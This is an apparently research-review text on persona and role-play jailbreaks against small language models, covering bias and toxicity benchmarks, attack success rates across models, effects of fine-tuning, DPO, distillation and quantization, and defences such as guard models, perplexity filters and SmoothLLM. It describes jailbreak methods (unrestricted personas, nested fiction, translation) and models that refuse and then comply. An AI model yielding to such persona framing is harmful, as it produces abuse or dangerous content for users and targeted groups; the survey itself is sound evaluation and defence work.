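
robustness = R + D

fairness = 1 − |S − C|

safety = (robustness + fairness) / 2

Suppose that in ten replies a model refuses four times, gives one unbiased answer, follows the stereotype four times and reverses it once. Its robustness is 0.5, its fairness is 0.7 and its safety is 0.6. Cantini and colleagues treat a category as safe if it scores at least 0.5. That is a low bar, because a model that always picks a group but splits its choices evenly also scores 0.5.

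Jailbreaks were tried only on the categories that passed, since the others had already failed. One jailbreak, role play as a superhero, cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety by 78%, the largest fall of any model, compared with 20% for Llama 3 70B and 33% for Llama 3 8B. But only one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's seven categories had passed, so the 78% is based on two sentences about sexual orientation and doesn't show that the model was generally more sensitive to personas than the others.

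*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models* (Cantini, Orsino and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's later and much larger benchmark, CLEAR-Bias. It has 200 basic requests in ten categories, three of which combine two characteristics, such as gender and ethnicity. Each request also has 21 jailbreak versions, for a total of 4,400 prompts including the originals. Three of the versions use role play, with a superhero, a famous scientist and an unrestricted persona that had circulated online in earlier years.

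Role play reduced safety by an average of 4%, compared with 34% for translating the request into a less common language. The role-play average is misleading because some models became safer and others less safe. The table shows the relative change in safety for the eight models above 5 billion parameters that had at least one safe category to attack.

| Model | Superhero | Scientist | Unrestricted persona |
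|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +43% | +42% | +51% |
| Phi-4 14B | −27% | +14% | +43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −53% | +9% | −97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −22% | +19% | +66% |
| DeepSeek V3 671B | −20% | −10% | −56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −40% | −16% | −77% |
| GPT-4o | −43% | +3% | +64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −25% | +7% | +56% |

The unrestricted persona nearly eliminated Gemma 2 27B's safety but made GPT-4o and Claude safer than at baseline. The gains probably occurred because some developers had trained their models to refuse this well-known text. If so, they may not extend to an unfamiliar persona. The superhero, though a much more innocent character, reduced safety on seven of these eight models. Its prompt also made demands about the form of the answer, so the difference between the superhero and the scientist can't be attributed to character alone.

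Model size explains little of the pattern, and how the developer trained the model seems to matter more. The unrestricted persona made the Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters safer, but it made both Google models in the table much less safe.

CLEAR-Bias used DeepSeek V3 as its judge. On 800 test replies, the judge's labels agreed strongly with the known labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). But it mislabeled 99 of the 200 replies that reversed a stereotype as following one. This error tends to make models look less fair, though it doesn't affect their robustness scores, which count both kinds of reply as failures.

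Both studies measure which group a model picks, not how hostile its language is, so these results can't be converted into toxicity scores.

### Role play on small models

Four small models appear in the two stereotype studies, and role play produced results for each of them.

| Model | Persona | Safe categories tested | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 1.6B | Superhero | 1 of 7 | +30% |
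| Gemma 2B | Superhero | 4 of 7 | +37% |
| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | Superhero | 5 of 7 | −29% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Superhero | 3 of 10 | −28% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Scientist | 3 of 10 | +31% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unrestricted persona | 3 of 10 | −57% |

The first three rows come from the 2024 study and the rest from CLEAR-Bias. Role play made small models safer about as often as it made them less safe. The largest absolute drop was roughly 0.3 on the 0-to-1 safety scale, for Gemma 2 2B. The figure for StableLM2 comes from two sentences about disability, which are too few to support any conclusion.

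Cantini and colleagues suggest that a model becomes safer when it recognises a jailbreak and protects itself. But a confused model could get the same scores, since a tester could easily count a reply that never completes the sentence as a refusal. In CLEAR-Bias, the judge therefore separates real refusals from misunderstandings. If misunderstandings made up too many of a model's apparent refusals (the cut-off was 33%), the researchers discarded that jailbreak for that model.

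Gemma 2 2B failed this check on three of the seven kinds of jailbreak: translation, disguised spelling and encoding, and instructions that discourage refusals. It passed on role play, so the 57% fall is more likely to reflect a real loss of safety. But the result covers only one small model and 60 basic requests.

Testing only safe categories also leaves the least safe models out of the results. On CLEAR-Bias, the original Gemma 2B had a baseline safety of 0.295 and scored below 0.5 in all ten categories, so the researchers did not attack it and could not measure a persona effect. A developer choosing between it and Gemma 2 2B might see a blank for the original model and a drop in safety for Gemma 2 2B, even though the original is less safe.

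Cantini and colleagues also compared successive generations of models. Newer models usually handled direct requests better, but several were more vulnerable to jailbreaks, including those that use fictional personas. The researchers think this is because newer models follow subtle instructions more closely. If so, small models may become more responsive to personas even as their baseline scores improve.

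### Which groups the models targeted

The measured effect of personas depends on whether a study looks at hostile language or stereotyped choices. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, average toxicity across all personas was highest in comments on sexual orientations (0.33), followed by genders (0.31), and lowest in comments on races (0.22). ChatGPT was more toxic about bisexual and asexual people than about heterosexual people, and more toxic about men and non-binary people than about women. Average toxicity was 0.10 for "African" and 0.29 for "Northern European".

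The figures for race and for men reverse the usual pattern of online abuse. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback had made ChatGPT careful about some groups and not others. The persona could also change the targets of the hostility. When ChatGPT played dictators, it was more toxic about countries in Europe and the Americas than about those in Africa and Asia, and it was especially toxic about former colonial powers.

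The Chinese study partly supports the idea that safeguards are uneven. Its models refused most often when a request concerned sexual orientation, disease, disability, race, ethnicity or religion. Toxicity was also comparatively low for ethnicity and disability on three of the four models. The models often refused requests about sexual orientation, but the replies they did give on that topic were among the most toxic. Physical appearance was another common target of toxic replies.

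When playing "a nasty person", the models produced their most toxic replies about everyday groups that a test limited to legally protected groups would have missed. The highest scores were 0.92 for younger sisters on DeepSeek, 0.72 for rural people on Qwen and 0.69 for sons on Hunyuan.

These comparisons are reliable only if the classifier scores replies about every group by the same standard. It may not, because a group's name can itself change the toxicity score. A tester can check this by swapping only the group's name in a fixed set of replies and scoring them again.

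Stereotype tests give a different ranking. On the basic CLEAR-Bias requests, average safety across the ten models was highest for religion (0.70) and sexual orientation (0.65), and lowest for socioeconomic status (0.31), disability (0.25) and age (0.24). These requests used no persona, so the scores show the models' baseline weaknesses. The same group's 2024 study found that disability was among the better protected categories, but with only two sentences per category, the choice of sentences could easily explain the difference.

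The HEXACO study does show how a persona changes bias. On Llama, low agreeableness raised the BBQ bias score for disability from 6.0% to 15.9%, for nationality from 5.1% to 12.2% and for religion from 7.2% to 11.8%. Religion was among the most biased categories on BBQ but the safest on CLEAR-Bias. The two benchmarks test different stereotypes with different questions, so a good score for a group on one is weak evidence that the group is protected in general.

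Among the small models, Gemma 2 2B closely followed the CLEAR-Bias average, with its best score for religion (0.65) and its worst for socioeconomic status (0.10) and age (0.15). The small models in the 2024 study had little in common in their scores. Gemma 2B scored zero on gender and a perfect 1 on ethnicity, while StableLM2 scored 0.45 on gender and zero on ethnicity. Someone deploying a small model can't assume it has the same weak points as another model of almost the same size.

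## How small models respond to persona prompts

The same kind of jailbreak template can triple the share of harmful replies from one small model and cut it to a seventh in another. Most such tests use requests for dangerous or forbidden advice. Most studies of toxic language in small models didn't use personas, so anyone interested in toxic text has to combine the two kinds of evidence.

### A survey of 59 small models

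*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* provides the largest body of results. Wang and colleagues tested 59 chat models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, plus two larger ones for comparison. They gave each model 70 harmful requests under 12 conditions: the bare request and 11 kinds of jailbreak. They used each model's default chat template, switched off random sampling and allowed replies of up to 512 tokens. A HarmBench classifier, built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

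Requests without a jailbreak had an attack success rate (ASR) above 0.5 on 22 of the 59 models. The ASR averaged over all 12 conditions exceeded 0.4 on 36 models, but that average is a poor measure of how well personas work, because several of the jailbreaks only add a computer-optimised string of text to the request.

The condition closest to a persona test inserts each request into human-written templates. Many such templates assign a persona but some do not, so the changes in the table reflect the templates' effect, which may differ from the effect of a persona alone.

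| Model | ASR, direct requests | ASR, human-written templates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.114 | 0.377 | +0.263 |
| StableLM-Zephyr-3B | 0.300 | 0.543 | +0.243 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.229 | 0.414 | +0.185 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.143 | 0.157 | +0.014 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.143 | 0.034 | −0.109 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.214 | 0.074 | −0.140 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 0.757 | 0.591 | −0.166 |
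| Dolly-v2-3B | 0.757 | 0.397 | −0.360 |
| MobiLlama-1B | 0.643 | 0.091 | −0.552 |

The templates lowered the ASR on more than half of the 59 models. Whether they raised or lowered it depended largely on the model's direct ASR. They raised it on about three-quarters of the 27 models with a direct ASR below 0.3 and lowered it on most of the 22 with a direct ASR above 0.5. Part of this pattern arises because an ASR can't go below 0 or above 1, which leaves a model at 0.1 little room to fall and one at 0.75 little room to rise. Those limits don't explain why MobiLlama-1B almost stopped producing harmful replies with the templates.

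In the StableLM family, the 1.6-billion-parameter model was more harmful than the 12-billion one both with and without the templates. Its ASR fell from 0.757 with direct requests to 0.591 with the templates, while the larger model's rose from 0.186 to 0.531. Comparing only these changes would make the smaller model seem more robust.

### Why a template can make a weak model look safer

Wang and colleagues think weak models lose track of long or complicated prompts and write something irrelevant, which the judge labels safe, so the attack success rate (ASR) falls. To test this, they had a judge model called Flow-Judge rate each reply's relevance to the harmful goal on a scale from 1 to 3. The model families that had seemed most resistant to complex jailbreaks had the lowest relevance scores, and their scores dropped the most from direct requests to jailbreaks.

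That is good evidence for the general explanation, but it leaves some doubt about whether the explanation applies to personas. The comparison averages ten kinds of single-turn jailbreak, so it doesn't isolate the human-written templates. A refusal may also get a low relevance score because it doesn't further the harmful goal. Confusion is still much more likely to be the cause for MobiLlama-1B, because a model that complied with 64% of requests without a template is unlikely to have detected the harm only when one was added.

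Llama-3.2-1B's results are harder to interpret because its direct ASR was already fairly low. The model may have failed to follow the templates, or Meta may have trained it to refuse well-known jailbreak texts. The CLEAR-Bias stereotype tests suggested something similar for Llama 3.1 8B, which became safer with all three role-play prompts. Which explanation is right matters to developers, because trained refusals protect against familiar texts, at least, whereas a model that couldn't follow the templates may still comply with a simpler prompt.

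Yi and colleagues also found that confusion can look like safety when they read replies from TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA and MobiLlama. These models did badly on safety with direct requests but surprisingly well with some jailbreaks, and their apparently safe replies were often meaningless phrases instead of refusals. Those jailbreaks used rare languages or pictures made of keyboard characters, which are harder to understand than a role. Persona tests of very small models still need to count irrelevant replies separately, or testers may mistake a failure to understand the prompt for safe behavior.

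### Hate speech and repetitive replies

Hate speech was among the categories with the lowest ASRs in the survey, along with legal opinions and health advice. Each averaged below 0.35 across all models and jailbreaks, compared with at least 0.5 for fraud, illegal activity and four other categories. Each category had only five requests, so the split between low and high categories is more reliable than the exact order.

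The hate speech figure is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't measure toxic language. The judge decided only whether a reply was unsafe and did not score how abusive its wording was, so the figure would not change if a persona made a model swear at the user throughout a reply about financial advice. The averages also combine persona templates with every other kind of jailbreak, so they can't show whether a discriminatory persona would raise the attack success rate for hate speech.

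Wang and colleagues also examined the quality of the successful jailbreak replies. In most of the weaker model families, more than 40% of the text repeated earlier word sequences. Dolly's repetition rate was 0.8, while the two larger comparison models stayed below 0.05. Dolly's replies still scored well on automatic measures of fluency and coherence, because repetitive text is highly predictable.

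Wang and colleagues conclude that poor writing limits the practical harm of jailbroken small models. This seems right for dangerous instructions, since vague, repetitive text won't help anyone build a weapon. It is much less reassuring for toxic text, because someone who wants to flood a forum with abuse may not mind repetition.

### Size and capability

In the survey, a small model's size had almost no relationship with its average attack success rate (ASR). Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares how the models rank on two measures, was +0.11. For two jailbreaks that automatically refine long templates, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50, so larger models tended to be more vulnerable to those.

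With the human-written templates, ASR also rose with model size in some series. It went from 0.051 in the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 0.414 in the 1-billion version, and from 0.406 in the smallest SmolLM model to 0.717 in the largest. In Qwen3, however, it peaked at 1.7 billion parameters and was lower at 4 billion. Comparing sizes within a series is better than comparing them across all 59 models, but even within a series, size doesn't reliably predict ASR.

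Yi and colleagues tested 13 small models and three larger ones and concluded that safety tends to decline as models get smaller, but their jailbreak results for the two series below show the opposite. The "nested fiction" column covers the jailbreak in their study that most resembles role play, because it hides the request inside layers of story with several characters.

| Model | ASR, direct requests | ASR, nested fiction | ASR, average of five jailbreaks |
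|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.079 | 0.28 | 0.343 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.013 | 0.52 | 0.419 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.008 | 0.76 | 0.504 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.074 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.047 | 0.20 | 0.235 |

The largest Qwen model was the safest when asked directly and the most harmful by every summary measure of the jailbreak results in the table. Yi and colleagues base their overall trend on models from different developers. Their smallest models include TinyLlama and MobileLLaMA, which had high ASRs on direct requests, while their larger ones include two Llama chat models that Meta had trained extensively for safety, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training. The two surveys' conclusions therefore differ more than their data do.

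Two studies report very different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same models. Wang and colleagues measured a direct ASR of 0.214 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.143 for Phi-3-mini, while Yi and colleagues measured averages of 0.020 and 0.014. One reason is that Wang and colleagues' 70 requests include legal, health and financial advice, which even careful models often give. But one of Yi and colleagues' five question sets covers similar topics, and the ASRs on it were still only 0.054 and 0.044. Yi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as their judge, so a difference between the judges probably explains part of the remaining gap.

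Capability matters more than size, although its effect depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues compared the attack success rate with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was −0.71 for direct requests and +0.54 for a jailbreak that builds up over several turns. More capable small models thus tended to refuse direct harmful requests more often, but they also complied with the multi-turn jailbreak more often. Correlations with the amount of training text were weaker, at −0.49 for direct requests and +0.14 for the multi-turn jailbreak.

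These correlations don't prove that capability causes either result. Capable models tend to come from companies that can afford more safety training, which could by itself lower the direct ASR. Wang and colleagues caution that even models from the same family can differ in undisclosed training data and methods.

### Context length

Microsoft released Phi-3-mini in two versions that differ in context length, the amount of text a model can process at once. One handles about 4,000 tokens and the other about 128,000. The templates raised the ASR of the shorter-context version only slightly, from 0.143 to 0.157, but raised that of the longer-context version from 0.171 to 0.291.

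Wang and colleagues suggest that a short-context model might truncate or forget part of a long jailbreak. Truncation seems unlikely for human-written templates, because several hundred words fit easily into 4,000 tokens. The extra training that lengthened the context may have made the model better at using instructions far back in the prompt, or altered its safety training. With only one pair of models, the cause remains uncertain.

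### Preference training

In the survey, small models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) after supervised fine-tuning were usually less safe than versions trained without DPO.

| Model | Direct, before DPO | Direct, after DPO | Templates, before DPO | Templates, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 0.186 | 0.457 | 0.360 | 0.543 |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 0.614 | 0.600 | 0.391 | 0.534 |
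| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 0.414 | 0.514 | 0.389 | 0.580 |

DPO barely changed how H2O-Danube-1.8B responded to direct requests but raised its attack success rate with human-written templates by 0.143. A developer who tested only direct requests would have missed the increase.

Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained with DPO often refused at first and then complied later in the same reply. They attribute this to preference data that mostly rewarded helpfulness and contained too few examples of good refusals. If so, the problem is the choice of data, and DPO with enough refusals among the preferred replies might improve safety. The researchers did not retrain a model to test this.

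### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model on text produced by a larger one, which can pass on the larger model's reasoning skills without its tendency to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek used this method to make versions of Qwen and Llama models that reason at length before answering. Yi and colleagues found an average direct attack success rate of 0.474 for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.059 for the ordinary Llama 3 8B.

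DeepSeek's smallest distilled Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.271 on direct requests and averaged 0.289 over all conditions. Human-written templates raised its ASR only slightly, to 0.289. Its main weakness was failing to recognise harmful requests, which a persona test alone would not reveal. Wang and colleagues compared it with two models of the same size whose training data also included safety reasoning. Those averaged only 0.067 and 0.016, so distillation doesn't have to make a small model unsafe.

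### How harmless fine-tuning affects toxicity

App developers often fine-tune a small model for tasks such as answering customers or writing in another language. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested whether this makes the model more toxic even when the training examples are harmless. They fine-tuned six models on the Dolly dataset, which contains 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses, and then gave them 2,400 prompts. Most were unfinished sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them chosen for severe toxicity, and the rest concerned race, gender, age and religion. The table gives the share of outputs that a hate speech classifier scored above 0.5.

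| Model | Base version | Developer's chat version | Chat version after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | Not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |

All four small models became more toxic after fine-tuning, and the two Gemma models lost all or nearly all of the reduction in toxicity from Google's own training. The fine-tuning took one pass through the data on a modest graphics processor, which means many hobbyists could make a model more toxic by accident.

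Hawkins and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may lose its safety training and return to the toxicity of its base version, or it may pick up a new style from the data. Gemma-2B ended well above its base version, which the first explanation alone can't account for. The six chat versions also converged, starting between 0.6% and 6.3% and finishing between 5.8% and 8.8%. Hawkins and colleagues had suggested that convergence would favour the second explanation. Six models are too few to show which explanation is right, and both processes could contribute.

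Toxicity was hard to predict in versions that other people had fine-tuned and shared online. One variant of Phi-3-mini reached 10.0%, while a variant of Gemma-2-2B that someone had altered to refuse less stayed at 0.8%, close to the original's 0.6%. Removing refusals evidently doesn't make a model toxic when the prompt contains no request for toxic output. The study did not include persona instructions, which might contain such a request. Baseline toxicity can change after fine-tuning, so a developer can't rely on the original model's scores.

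Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to personas. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods on harmless material such as school mathematics.

The researchers ran the experiment on a main model with 8 billion parameters and repeated it on others, including Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They then tried five prompt-based jailbreaks, two of which assign a persona.

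After a little training, the training method made hardly any difference. After much more training, the attack success rate (ASR) under an unrestricted persona rose fastest with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and stayed lowest with ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for preferring unsafe replies to safe ones. Across the five jailbreaks, ORPO's advantage appeared mainly after long training, on both legal reasoning and mathematics. Averaged over all training lengths, ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics had a lower ASR than every alternative except ORPO. On the other three subjects, the methods' ASRs were too close to distinguish.

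Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that scores on ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark, barely changed during fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with the increases that Hawkins and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different training data, models and toxicity tests. A developer who fine-tunes a small model should repeat both the baseline and the persona test on the finished version.

### What quantization does

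Most people who run a model on a phone or laptop use a quantized version, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. The two surveys largely agree that quantization does not make jailbreaks more successful. Wang and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 models with versions compressed to 4 or 8 bits and found slightly lower attack success rates, with a reduction of 15.9% for the best method. Yi and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the same compression methods and saw little change, or sometimes a small improvement.

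A model with a lower ASR can still be worse in other ways. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) measured toxicity, stereotypes and general ability in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with AWQ, a widely used quantization method. The toxicity figures are high because the prompts asked for toxic text about particular groups.

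| Version | Toxic outputs | Stereotype bias score | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% | 3.8 | 63.1% |
| 8-bit | 88.2% | 5.7 | 62.0% |
| 4-bit | 76.6% | 7.0 | 64.8% |
| 3-bit | 52.4% | 13.0 | 42.6% |

The 3-bit version wrote much less toxic text, but its stereotype score more than tripled and it lost about a third of its accuracy on general knowledge. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that shorter outputs did not explain most of the drop in toxicity. But heavy compression also reduced the share of useful answers, so toxicity may have fallen partly because the model became less capable, which is also why weak models can look resistant to jailbreaks.

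Bias did not rise in every compressed model. The 3-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B had the same stereotype score as the original, although its toxic outputs fell from 56.5% to 19.4%. In another test, the models wrote toxic text as members of a demographic group, a simple form of persona. Compression rarely changed the differences in toxicity between groups by more than 5 percentage points. None of these studies compared a small model's toxicity with and without a persona both before and after quantization, so testers should use the exact compressed file that users will run.

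### A matched persona test of Mistral models

A test from May 2026 isolates the effect of the persona much better than the surveys do. An independent researcher gave models 30 harmful requests, with and without an instruction to answer as a well-known character. Only the character's name varied in the wording of that instruction. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 1 using the StrongREJECT instructions, and the researcher read a sample of the high-scoring ones to confirm that they contained real harmful content.

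The test covered several Mistral models, from 3 billion parameters up to the company's largest, and five models of 8 to 26 billion parameters from other developers. When given a persona, every Mistral model had a harm score between 0.45 and 0.51. The other developers' models averaged about 0.04, and the highest score any of them had with a single type of character was 0.17.

Mistral's newer models had much lower harm scores at baseline, without a persona. The 8-billion-parameter model from December 2025 scored 0.17 at baseline, and its persona effect was about 0.3. Two models from March and May 2026 scored 0.03 to 0.04 at baseline, but their persona effects were 0.43 to 0.46. Mistral had apparently taught them to refuse direct requests, but not to refuse while playing a persona. A buyer comparing only the baselines would have seen a large improvement in safety, even though harm scores with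 a persona hardly changed.

Villains raised the harm score most, morally mixed characters less, and heroes least. Even heroes raised it slightly above the baseline on most models, so a character's hostility can't fully explain the increase. Telling a model to answer as anyone other than the usual assistant may make it somewhat less likely to refuse, which is consistent with the effect of neutral personas on ChatGPT.

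Several of the other developers' models played the characters just as readily but still refused nearly all the harmful requests. This supports the view that safety training can cover in-character requests if developers include enough of them.

When the researcher asked the 8-billion-parameter model to list characters it resembled, it named the same fictional murderer about half the time. It did so much less often with the system prompt from Mistral's own chat service, which shows that a bare downloaded model and the same model inside a product can behave differently. The chat service was still vulnerable to persona instructions, so this result does not mean that the system prompt prevents harmful replies.

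The evidence has limits. With 30 requests, a single reply can shift an average by about 0.03, which is far too little to explain a gap of 0.4. One person designed and ran the test, and a language model sorted the characters into heroes and villains. The requests were for dangerous information, so the scores do not measure insults or hate speech.

The test included only one small language model, Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model, so it can't show how a typical model of that size responds. Mistral's small and large models had nearly the same scores, which makes the company's training a more likely cause of those scores than model size.

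### Ordinary personalities combined with a jailbreak

A persona that seems harmless by itself can change how a model responds to a separate jailbreak. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, put ordinary descriptions of the Big Five personality traits in the system prompts of seven models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, the attack success rate was 0% with and without the descriptions.

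Adding a jailbreak to the request changed the results. On Llama-2-7B, a conscientious personality raised one jailbreak's attack success rate (ASR) from 2% to 58%, but raised another's by only 4 points and did not change a third's. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the personalities cut a different jailbreak's ASR from 54% to 2%. No trait was consistently safe or unsafe. Fifteen role prompts that users had shared online also varied in effect, from 10 points below a 14% baseline to 50 points above it.

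The 0% result conflicts with *Persona Non Grata*, whose personality prompts raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B on plain harmful requests from 3.3% to 17.3%. The two studies used different descriptions, requests and judges, and any of these could account for the gap. Nobody has repeated Park and colleagues' experiment on models below 5 billion parameters. When a developer gives a small model a friendly character in an app, safety tests need to include that character's system prompt, because results for the model without it may not carry over.

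### Paired role-play requests

Two smaller studies compared direct requests with role play on a mix of small and larger models. Gurung and colleagues, students at Aalborg University, wrapped each of 520 harmful requests in three role-play templates, making 1,560 versions. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) used 50 direct requests and 50 role-play prompts, which included unrestricted personas and fictional characters.

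| Model | Role-play prompts | ASR, direct requests | ASR, role play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50 | 4% | 2% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 1,560 | 22.8% | 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 46% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,560 | 71.2% | 81.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 1,560 | 36.5% | 86.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 50 | 0% | 14% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,560 | 3.8% | 4.1% |

Role play had almost no average effect on the two small models. Mistral-7B became more harmful in both studies, which agrees with the May 2026 test even though Mistral-7B is an older model. The results again varied more with the model's developer than with its size.

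Personas moved Phi-3-mini's ASR in opposite directions. An instructor persona lowered it to 15.8%, while a narrative persona and a formal, institutional one raised it to about 27%. Averaging the three gives 23.1%, which makes it look as if personas had no effect.

The Aalborg students' baselines are surprisingly high. Yi and colleagues measured an ASR of only 1% for Phi-3-mini on requests from the same AdvBench collection, also using a version of Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The students had compressed their models to 4 bits, but given the quantization results above, this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. A difference in prompt formatting might explain it. The large increase for Falcon-7B may also be unreliable, because when people labelled 50 of its replies, their agreement with the judge was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.81 for Phi-3-mini).

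Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated their judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower harm rates. They also counted partly harmful replies as successes. Their figures for Llama-3.2-3B come from two harmful replies to direct requests and one to role play, which don't show a difference between the two. The same model had an ASR of 82% when the prompts presented harmful requests as hypothetical or fictional without assigning a persona. The judge labeled few of those replies fully harmful, but the contrast shows that a small model that passes a persona test may not handle other kinds of fiction safely.

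The Aalborg students also tested an output filter, Qwen3Guard, which reads a finished reply and decides whether to block it. It cut the role-play ASR on all six models to between 0.2% and 3.3%, with the highest rate on Phi-3-mini, the only small model in the test. The students ran the filter only on replies that the judge had already labelled harmful, so the test didn't measure how often it would block harmless role play. The filter has 8 billion parameters, about twice as many as Phi-3-mini, so a phone that can barely hold Phi-3-mini would have no room for the filter.

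## Which defences reduce the effect on small models

A phone app needs a lighter defence than the Aalborg students' output filter. A developer can screen or alter the prompt before the model reads it, change the model itself, or screen the reply. Wang and colleagues tested four light prompt defences on all 59 models in their survey, and adversarial training, which changes the model, on three.

| Defence | Effect on attack success rate (ASR) | Extra memory | Extra delay |
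|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Near zero for random-looking text, almost no change for fluent rewrites | 563 MB | 7.5 ms |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | Roughly halved for most jailbreaks | 2,886 MB | 3.3 ms |
| Retokenization | Down to about 0.2 for most jailbreaks | 8 MB | 30 ms |
| Safety reminders | Reduced by at most 16% | None | Almost none |
| Adversarial training | From 0.58 to 0.10 on average (three models) | None | None |

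The delays were measured on a server with professional graphics processors, so a phone would take longer. Memory is likely to be the tighter limit. Wang and colleagues also ran four small models on a phone with 16 GB of memory, of which about 6 GB was free for a model. Llama Guard 3-1B would use nearly half of the free memory.

The defence tests used the survey's 70 harmful requests, so they can't show how often a defence would block or garble a harmless one.

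### Filters for unnatural text

A perplexity filter uses a second language model to measure how surprising a prompt is. Wang and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and slid a window of ten tokens along the prompt. For the window that starts at token j,

perplexity(j) = exp(−(1/10) × Σᵢ log P(token i | all earlier tokens))

where the sum covers the ten tokens in the window. If GPT-2 gives each of them a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If each has a probability of 1 in 5,000, it is 5,000. The filter rejects a prompt if any window exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set just high enough to let plain harmful questions through.

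The filter works very well against jailbreaks that add a computer-optimised string of near-random tokens. It should do little against persona instructions, because an ordinary sentence telling a model to answer as a retired sea captain contains nothing improbable. Results for other fluent jailbreaks support this. On Qwen2.5-3B, the filter barely reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of two methods that use a language model to rewrite the request, from 0.629 to 0.614 for one and from 0.451 to 0.414 for the other.

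Surprisingly, the filter did reduce the ASR of human-written templates, from 0.311 to 0.106 on Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.717 to 0.249 on SmolLM-1.7B. Length probably explains part of this. The threshold comes from short questions, and a long template contains many more windows that might exceed it. If each window had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 15-token question, with 6 windows, would have a 6% chance of rejection, while a 400-token template, with 391 windows, would have a 98% chance. Real windows overlap, so the true difference would be smaller. Still, a long, innocent description of a game character would run a similar risk, so the filter is a poor way to tell harmful personas from harmless ones.

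### Guard models that screen the prompt

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe and to name the type of harm. The app sends each prompt to the guard first and passes it on only if the guard labels it safe. Llama Guard 3-1B, which Meta fine-tuned from its smallest Llama 3.2 model, halved the ASR of most jailbreaks but reduced that of one method by only 2%. That method surrounds the request with a long, elaborate template, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the deceptive material in the template interferes with the classification. Many persona prompts also surround a short request with a lot of other text.

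Yi and colleagues report far better results with a larger guard, Llama Guard 3 8B. The table shows the ASR for their nested-fiction jailbreak.

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 8B | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| MiniCPM 1B | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

A guard with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter, or 4 GB at 4 bits, while the models it protected in these tests have only 1 to 4 billion parameters. The near-zero rates may also understate the harm, because Yi and colleagues used the same guard to judge the replies. If the guard misses some kind of harm in a prompt, it may well miss the same harm in the reply, and the test then counts the defence as successful. The results are good evidence that a large guard detects this template, but weaker evidence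 that almost no harm got through.

SmoothLLM, which doesn't need a guard, makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each, runs the model on every copy and combines the replies. The changes disrupt many jailbreaks, but each extra copy adds computation. A phone that generates 20 tokens a second needs 10 seconds for a 200-token reply, and would need 100 seconds to process ten copies one after another.

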